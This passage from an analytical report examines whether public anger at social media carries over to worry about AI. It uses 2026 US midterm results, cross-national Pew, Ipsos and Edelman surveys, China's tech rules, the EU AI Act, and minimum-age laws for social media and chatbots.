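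The groups that only attacked candidates had the best record, which they describe as 11 wins out of 11. That counts Husted twice because both groups targeted him. Gage points out that most of the others were also Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost his seat in Los Angeles. A national swing to the Democrats can't easily explain his loss, but one race isn't enough to show that AI money now hurts candidates.

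Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar mistake on a larger scale. It scored every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then were "boosters". That figure means little without the same count for the Republicans who kept their seats.

### Where AI ranked

Very few voters named AI as their main concern, but more than half said it mattered to their vote. The table combines polls reported by Hashim and colleagues, by Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and by Gage.

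| Poll, 2026 | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote | Under 0.5% |
| The same pollsters in battleground states, October | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI as the country's most important problem | 3% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers as the country's most important issue | 3% |
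| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

The two kinds of question measure different things because voters can name only one top issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. Voters in the Times/Siena poll also had to think of AI themselves, whereas the exit poll mentioned it. A voter who chose a Democrat because of high prices could truthfully call data centers a major factor if they blamed the centers for their electricity bill.

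AI tied for 19th in the national Times/Siena poll, far behind the economy at 22%, but in the battleground states it ranked above crime and guns. Even the low figures are a change from 2024, when, Reason notes, nobody would have named data centers.

The campaign group Climate Power says a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Suppose that 3% of voters chose mainly on AI, favoured Democrats by that margin, and would otherwise have split evenly. AI would then have added about 0.6 points to Democrats' lead (0.03 × 21). That could decide a very close race, but not an election in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. This rough estimate leaves out people whom AI made angrier about prices or corruption, and there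 may have been many more of them.

Other evidence also points to a modest effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. But Democrats won easily that year, so most large groups of voters would have backed them. Most Republicans also opposed local data centers and still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason, which argues that data centers did matter, concedes that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that the issue stopped distinguishing candidates once everyone had turned against data centers. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements.

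Hashim concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. That is compatible with WilmerHale's view that AI is newly prominent, which describes what candidates talked about rather than what voters did. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* (The Information, 2026) goes further and attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, which is defensible if "partly" means a small part. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, thinks politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues add that abortion and gun safety have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet people who vote on them can swing elections. For now, such voters probably matter more in primaries and town meetings, where few people take part.

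### Like the coalition against social media?

Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, as anger at social media did, but the opponents agree more about what they want. The parties never agreed on what platforms should remove, but Republicans and Democrats who expect a data center to raise their electricity bills can sign the same petition.

Their representatives in Washington agree less about data centers. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, although the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Republican voters seem to be more hostile to data centers than the Republicans they elect, whereas politicians of both parties were at least as hostile to social media as their voters were.

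The clearest echo of the techlash was in the Democrats' campaign, which attacked the power of technology companies. Casey Newton of Platformer thought voters were partly rejecting the administration's support for "Big Tech oligarchy", according to Newsroom America. The left had long made this complaint, but the industry's closeness to Trump gave it more force. The campaign focused more on wealth and influence than on news feeds or stolen data, so it seems to reflect newer grievances against the same companies more than anger left over from 2018.

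Newton also warned Democrats not to repeat Congress's failure to regulate social media. Hashim expects a strong law on frontier models within months, but Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think the party's very different winners may divide over what to do. Opponents of data centers depend less on Congress because a town can refuse permission for a building, which it could not do with Facebook's news feed. But as Newton points out, a company can build its data center somewhere else, and the residents who stopped it will have no more say than before over the AI that runs there.

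## Does the pattern hold outside the United States?

The pattern holds only loosely abroad. People tend to be more worried about AI in countries where opinions of social media are worse, but the link is moderate and depends heavily on the United States and Australia. Laws follow public worry even less closely. The European Union proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and South Korea passed a general AI law although its people were the least worried of all those Pew surveyed.

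### Social media and AI in the same countries

If anger at social media carries over to AI, the countries most hostile to social media should also be the most wary of AI. Pew has asked about both. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations*, asked people in 19 advanced economies whether social media had been good or bad for democracy in their country. The survey ended in June 2022, so opinions of ChatGPT can't have affected the answers. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about AI. The table shows eight of the 16 countries in both surveys.

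| Country | Social media bad for democracy, 2022 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 | Trust own country to regulate AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 50% | 44% |
| Netherlands | 54% | 34% | 68% |
| France | 51% | 35% | 47% |
| Australia | 50% | 49% | 65% |
| Germany | 41% | 29% | 70% |
| Italy | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| South Korea | 32% | 16% | 55% |
| Japan | 23% | 28% | 41% |

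Across all 16 countries, the correlation between negative views of social media and worry about AI is 0.51. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in 20. Americans and Australians were negative about both technologies, while Israelis, Japanese and South Koreans were fairly relaxed about both. But the Dutch had the second-worst opinion of social media and were slightly less worried about AI than average. Italians were in the middle on social media and as worried about AI as Americans. Poles were the least likely to call social media bad for democracy (15%), yet they worried about AI a little more than the French did.

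Pew's survey method may exaggerate the link. Americans and Australians mostly answered online, while people in the other 14 countries spoke to an interviewer, and people may be more willing to complain online. The correlation is 0.40 without the United States. Without Australia as well, it is 0.33, which could easily be due to chance.

Carry-over could explain a fair amount of Americans' greater worry about AI. Among the other 15 countries, each extra 10 percentage points calling social media bad for democracy went with about 3 extra points worried about AI. Americans were 27 points more negative about social media than the average for those countries, which would correspond to about 9 points more worry about AI. The actual gap was 14 points. This estimate probably overstates carry-over, because countries that differ in their opinion of social media also differ in many other ways.

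Ipsos's 2026 survey of attitudes to AI in 32 countries gives a somewhat stronger result. Across the 18 countries it shares with Pew's 2022 survey, the share of people who call social media bad for democracy correlates at −0.66 with the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and at 0.53 with the share who feel nervous about it. Those countries include Singapore and Malaysia, which Pew left out of its AI survey. People in both had a good opinion of social media, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asians as consistently the most optimistic about AI. Southeast Asians also trust their own governments the most to regulate AI, so their opinion of social media may not be the reason for their optimism.

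Poorer countries mostly fit the pattern. Pew Research Center's *Majorities in most countries surveyed say social media is good for democracy* adds eight emerging economies. In each of them, most people thought social media had been good for democracy, including 77% in both Nigeria and Mexico. People in most of these countries were also less worried about AI than Americans were. Brazil is an exception, because most Brazilians approved of social media but 48% were more concerned than excited about AI.

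The question about democracy covers only one complaint about social media. Ipsos' *Majorities in all countries now support banning under-14s from using social media* (2025) reports that an average of 71% across 30 countries would ban children under 14 from it. People in Poland or India may think social media helps democracy but harms their children. If worry about children is what carries over to AI, Pew's comparison could miss it.

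### Young people abroad

Comparisons within countries give less support to the idea that anger at social media has carried over to AI. People who expect AI to repeat the harms of social media have usually spent a lot of time on social media, but Poushter and colleagues found that people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. In Greece, 20% of those online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those who were online less often. In all 27 countries where Pew Research Center asked whether social media was good for democracy, users were also at least 10 percentage points more likely than non-users to say it was.

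Some of this is due to age. Older people were more worried about AI than the young in 18 of the 25 countries, often by a wide margin, such as 59% against 18% in Greece. They were also more likely to think badly of social media in about half the countries where Pew asked. A general unease with new technology would explain both.

The age gap was smallest in the United States, at seven points, even before young Americans' opinion of AI worsened further in 2026. Young people in Greece, Japan and Poland grew up using much the same apps without becoming as wary of AI. Something more specific to the United States, such as the market for entry-level jobs, may therefore have shaped young Americans' views of AI more than their experience with the apps did.

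### Prosperity, trust and foreign companies

People in fast-growing economies may welcome AI because technology has recently made them richer. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that excitement about AI seems tied to a country's economic outlook. The same optimism could also lead people to approve of social media, so the two attitudes could be correlated without one causing the other.

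This may help explain the gap between rich and poor countries, but not the differences among rich ones. When Edelman (2026) asked people in 28 countries whether life would be better for the next generation, the ten least hopeful countries were all rich, from France (6%) to Canada (16%). In the nine of those ten that Pew surveyed about AI, the share of people who were mainly concerned ranged from 28% in Japan to 50% in Italy, with no sign that the least hopeful countries were the most worried. Even the gap between rich and poor countries is modest in Pew's figures, with a median of 36% in the 16 advanced economies and 31% in the other nine countries. In India, which had one of the lowest figures, about a quarter of people gave none of Pew's three answers.

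People's trust in their own country to regulate AI predicts worry about AI roughly as well as their opinion of social media does. Across the 25 countries, the share who have this trust has a correlation of −0.51 with the share who are mainly concerned about AI. Trust also explains some of the exceptions to the social media pattern. Only 22% of Greeks and 37% of Italians trust their country to regulate AI, and both are more worried than their views of social media would suggest. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trust theirs, and both are less worried than their views of social media would suggest.

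But distrust of government doesn't seem to explain the link between attitudes to social media and attitudes to AI. Among the 16 countries, those that distrust their own regulators are hardly more negative about social media than the rest. Adjusting for trust in regulators makes the link slightly stronger, at 0.58. The adjustment is imperfect because people who like AI may expect it to be easy to regulate. General trust in institutions would be a better measure, and it is much higher in poorer countries. Edelman (2026) gives developing countries an average of 66 on its trust index and developed ones 49.

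Countries that distrust foreign companies don't seem to worry more about AI, which is evidence against the idea that people abroad resent it because so much of it is American. Edelman asked people in eight countries how much they trusted domestic and foreign companies. The Japanese (29%) and Germans (34%) trusted foreign companies least, but they aren't very worried about AI. Brazilians trusted foreign companies much more (53%) and are among the most worried. Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds* reports that South Koreans trust domestic companies 28 points more than foreign ones, yet they worry least about AI. Americans are as worried as anyone, although the best-known AI companies are their own.

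The most direct comparison would be trust in the technology industry, where the United States also stands out: by Edelman's measure, American trust fell more than twice as far as global trust between 2012 and 2021. The latest year's changes don't fit carry-over well. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide. Social media was the only kind of business to gain trust, though it still ranked last, so growing anger at social media can't have caused the fall.

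Using AI without trusting it is also common around the world, so explaining it in the United States doesn't require causes specific to that country. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% used AI regularly, 46% were willing to trust it and 70% thought it needed regulation.

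### China

Pew didn't ask either question in China, but other surveys suggest that Chinese people trust both technology companies and AI. According to Jones, trust in technology companies rose in China in the latest Edelman survey and is about 30 points higher there than in the United States. The gap is even wider for AI companies.

Carry-over could explain this, since people who never turned against platforms would have no anger to bring to AI, but Chinese respondents also report high trust in general. Edelman found that 90% of them trusted Chinese companies and 73% trusted foreign ones, while 60% of Americans trusted American companies. Jones attributes China's high figures to tight control of information and a limited free press. Some respondents may also be reluctant to criticise institutions to a pollster.

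*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found more caution than the headline figures suggest. In 68 interviews at a high school, students and teachers raised concerns about privacy, copyright and accountability for mistakes, all familiar from the techlash. Lai and colleagues also surveyed 934 people and found that those who used AI more trusted it more. The respondents' average age was 29 and two-thirds had a degree, so the survey is weak evidence about the country as a whole. An analysis of 595,403 posts about AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from January 2023 to September 2024 found no systematic change in how favourable the posts were. American concern jumped during that period. Weibo is censored, though, so a similar jump in China might not have shown up there.

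China's government led a kind of techlash, and it evidently didn't need an angry public to move from restricting platforms to restricting chatbots. In 2021 officials fined the online retailer Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its dominant position. They also limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots, including a reminder to take a break after two hours.

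### Did Europe's platform laws lead to the AI Act?

The European Union regulated platforms earlier and more strictly than the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations use personal data. The Digital Services Act makes platforms deal with illegal posts and explain how they rank content. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest companies from favouring their own services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed those two acts in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021.

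The Commission can't have learned much from the platform laws about how to regulate AI, because only four months separated the proposals. All three proposals came out of the same effort to regulate digital technology, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation in 2019. The Commission proposed the GDPR even earlier, in 2012, before the techlash began.

The AI Act also looks more like a law on lifts or medical devices than one on social media. Companies must assess a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, before they sell it. The original proposal barely covered chatbots, beyond requiring that people know they were talking to a machine.

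The platform laws had more influence after ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act and required developers of the most powerful ones to assess "systemic risks", a term the Digital Services Act already used for the dangers of very large platforms. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to treat those platforms' recommendation software as high-risk AI. Negotiators later dropped the idea, but the vote shows that some members saw the AI Act as another chance to regulate social media.

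Regulators have also applied platform-era law directly to chatbots. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the GDPR and the lack of age checks. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month. The Digital Services Act may matter more in future, because its strictest duties can apply to a search engine with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million.

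Public anger at social media explains little of this. In 2022 most people in seven of the ten EU countries that Wike and colleagues surveyed thought social media was good for democracy. Americans were far more hostile to it but got no comparable federal law. Europeans may have had more confidence in the regulator. Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 54% in nine member states trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively.

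In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk AI. The start date for most of these systems would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and for AI built into products such as machinery, from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready and that simpler rules would help European businesses compete. American officials and companies had also been pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

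The proposed delay came while Europeans were still worried about AI. Earlier that year, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited in all nine EU countries in Pew's survey. Few voters follow the timetable for technical standards, so policymakers usually listen to business on such questions even when the public is uneasy.

Law also follows opinion only loosely in South Korea, but there a law passed without widespread public concern. Parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and a few months later only 16% of South Koreans told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI.

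### Minimum ages, from social media to chatbots

Australia has gone furthest in keeping children off social media. Since December 10, 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that platforms had restricted 4.7 million accounts by January 2026, according to the OECD. Denmark, France, Malaysia and Spain have announced or begun passing similar limits.

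The Australian law stops a 15-year-old from having an Instagram account but not from using an ordinary chatbot. It applies to services that exist largely to let users interact with one another, and a conversation with a chatbot has only one user. Australia regulates chatbots separately, through industry codes that the regulator registered in September 2025 and which took effect in March 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must keep children from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which can mean checking users' ages.

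Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 had a similar gap. It covered chatbots that search the web or let users share the output, but not those that only chat one-on-one with a user. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content.

The European Parliament came closest to treating social media and AI alike. In November 2025 it voted by 483 to 92 for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. The vote wasn't binding, but it applied a limit designed for social media to chatbots almost unchanged. *Social media ban*, a guide from the German education portal Deutscher Bildungsserver, notes that some advocates would rather regulate the platforms than their users. Australia has in effect chosen age limits for social media and product rules for chatbots.

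The public also seems to treat social media and AI differently. Ipsos (2026) found that support for banning children from social media had grown in almost every country since 2024, while a much smaller share wanted to ban AI in schools. In India, 78% support the social media ban and 26% support the AI ban, according to Ipsos' *India's Education Paradox* (2026). Australians are more consistent. Ipsos' *Australians display strong support for technology restrictions* reports that eight in ten support a social media ban for under-14s, and that Australians are among the least supportive of AI in schools.

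India's figures are evidence against the idea that anger at social media spreads to any new technology aimed at children. They don't show that Indian parents would welcome a companion chatbot, because people who are asked about schools think of homework and exams. It would be fairer to ask the same parents whether their child should be allowed an Instagram account, and whether the child should be allowed a companion chatbot.
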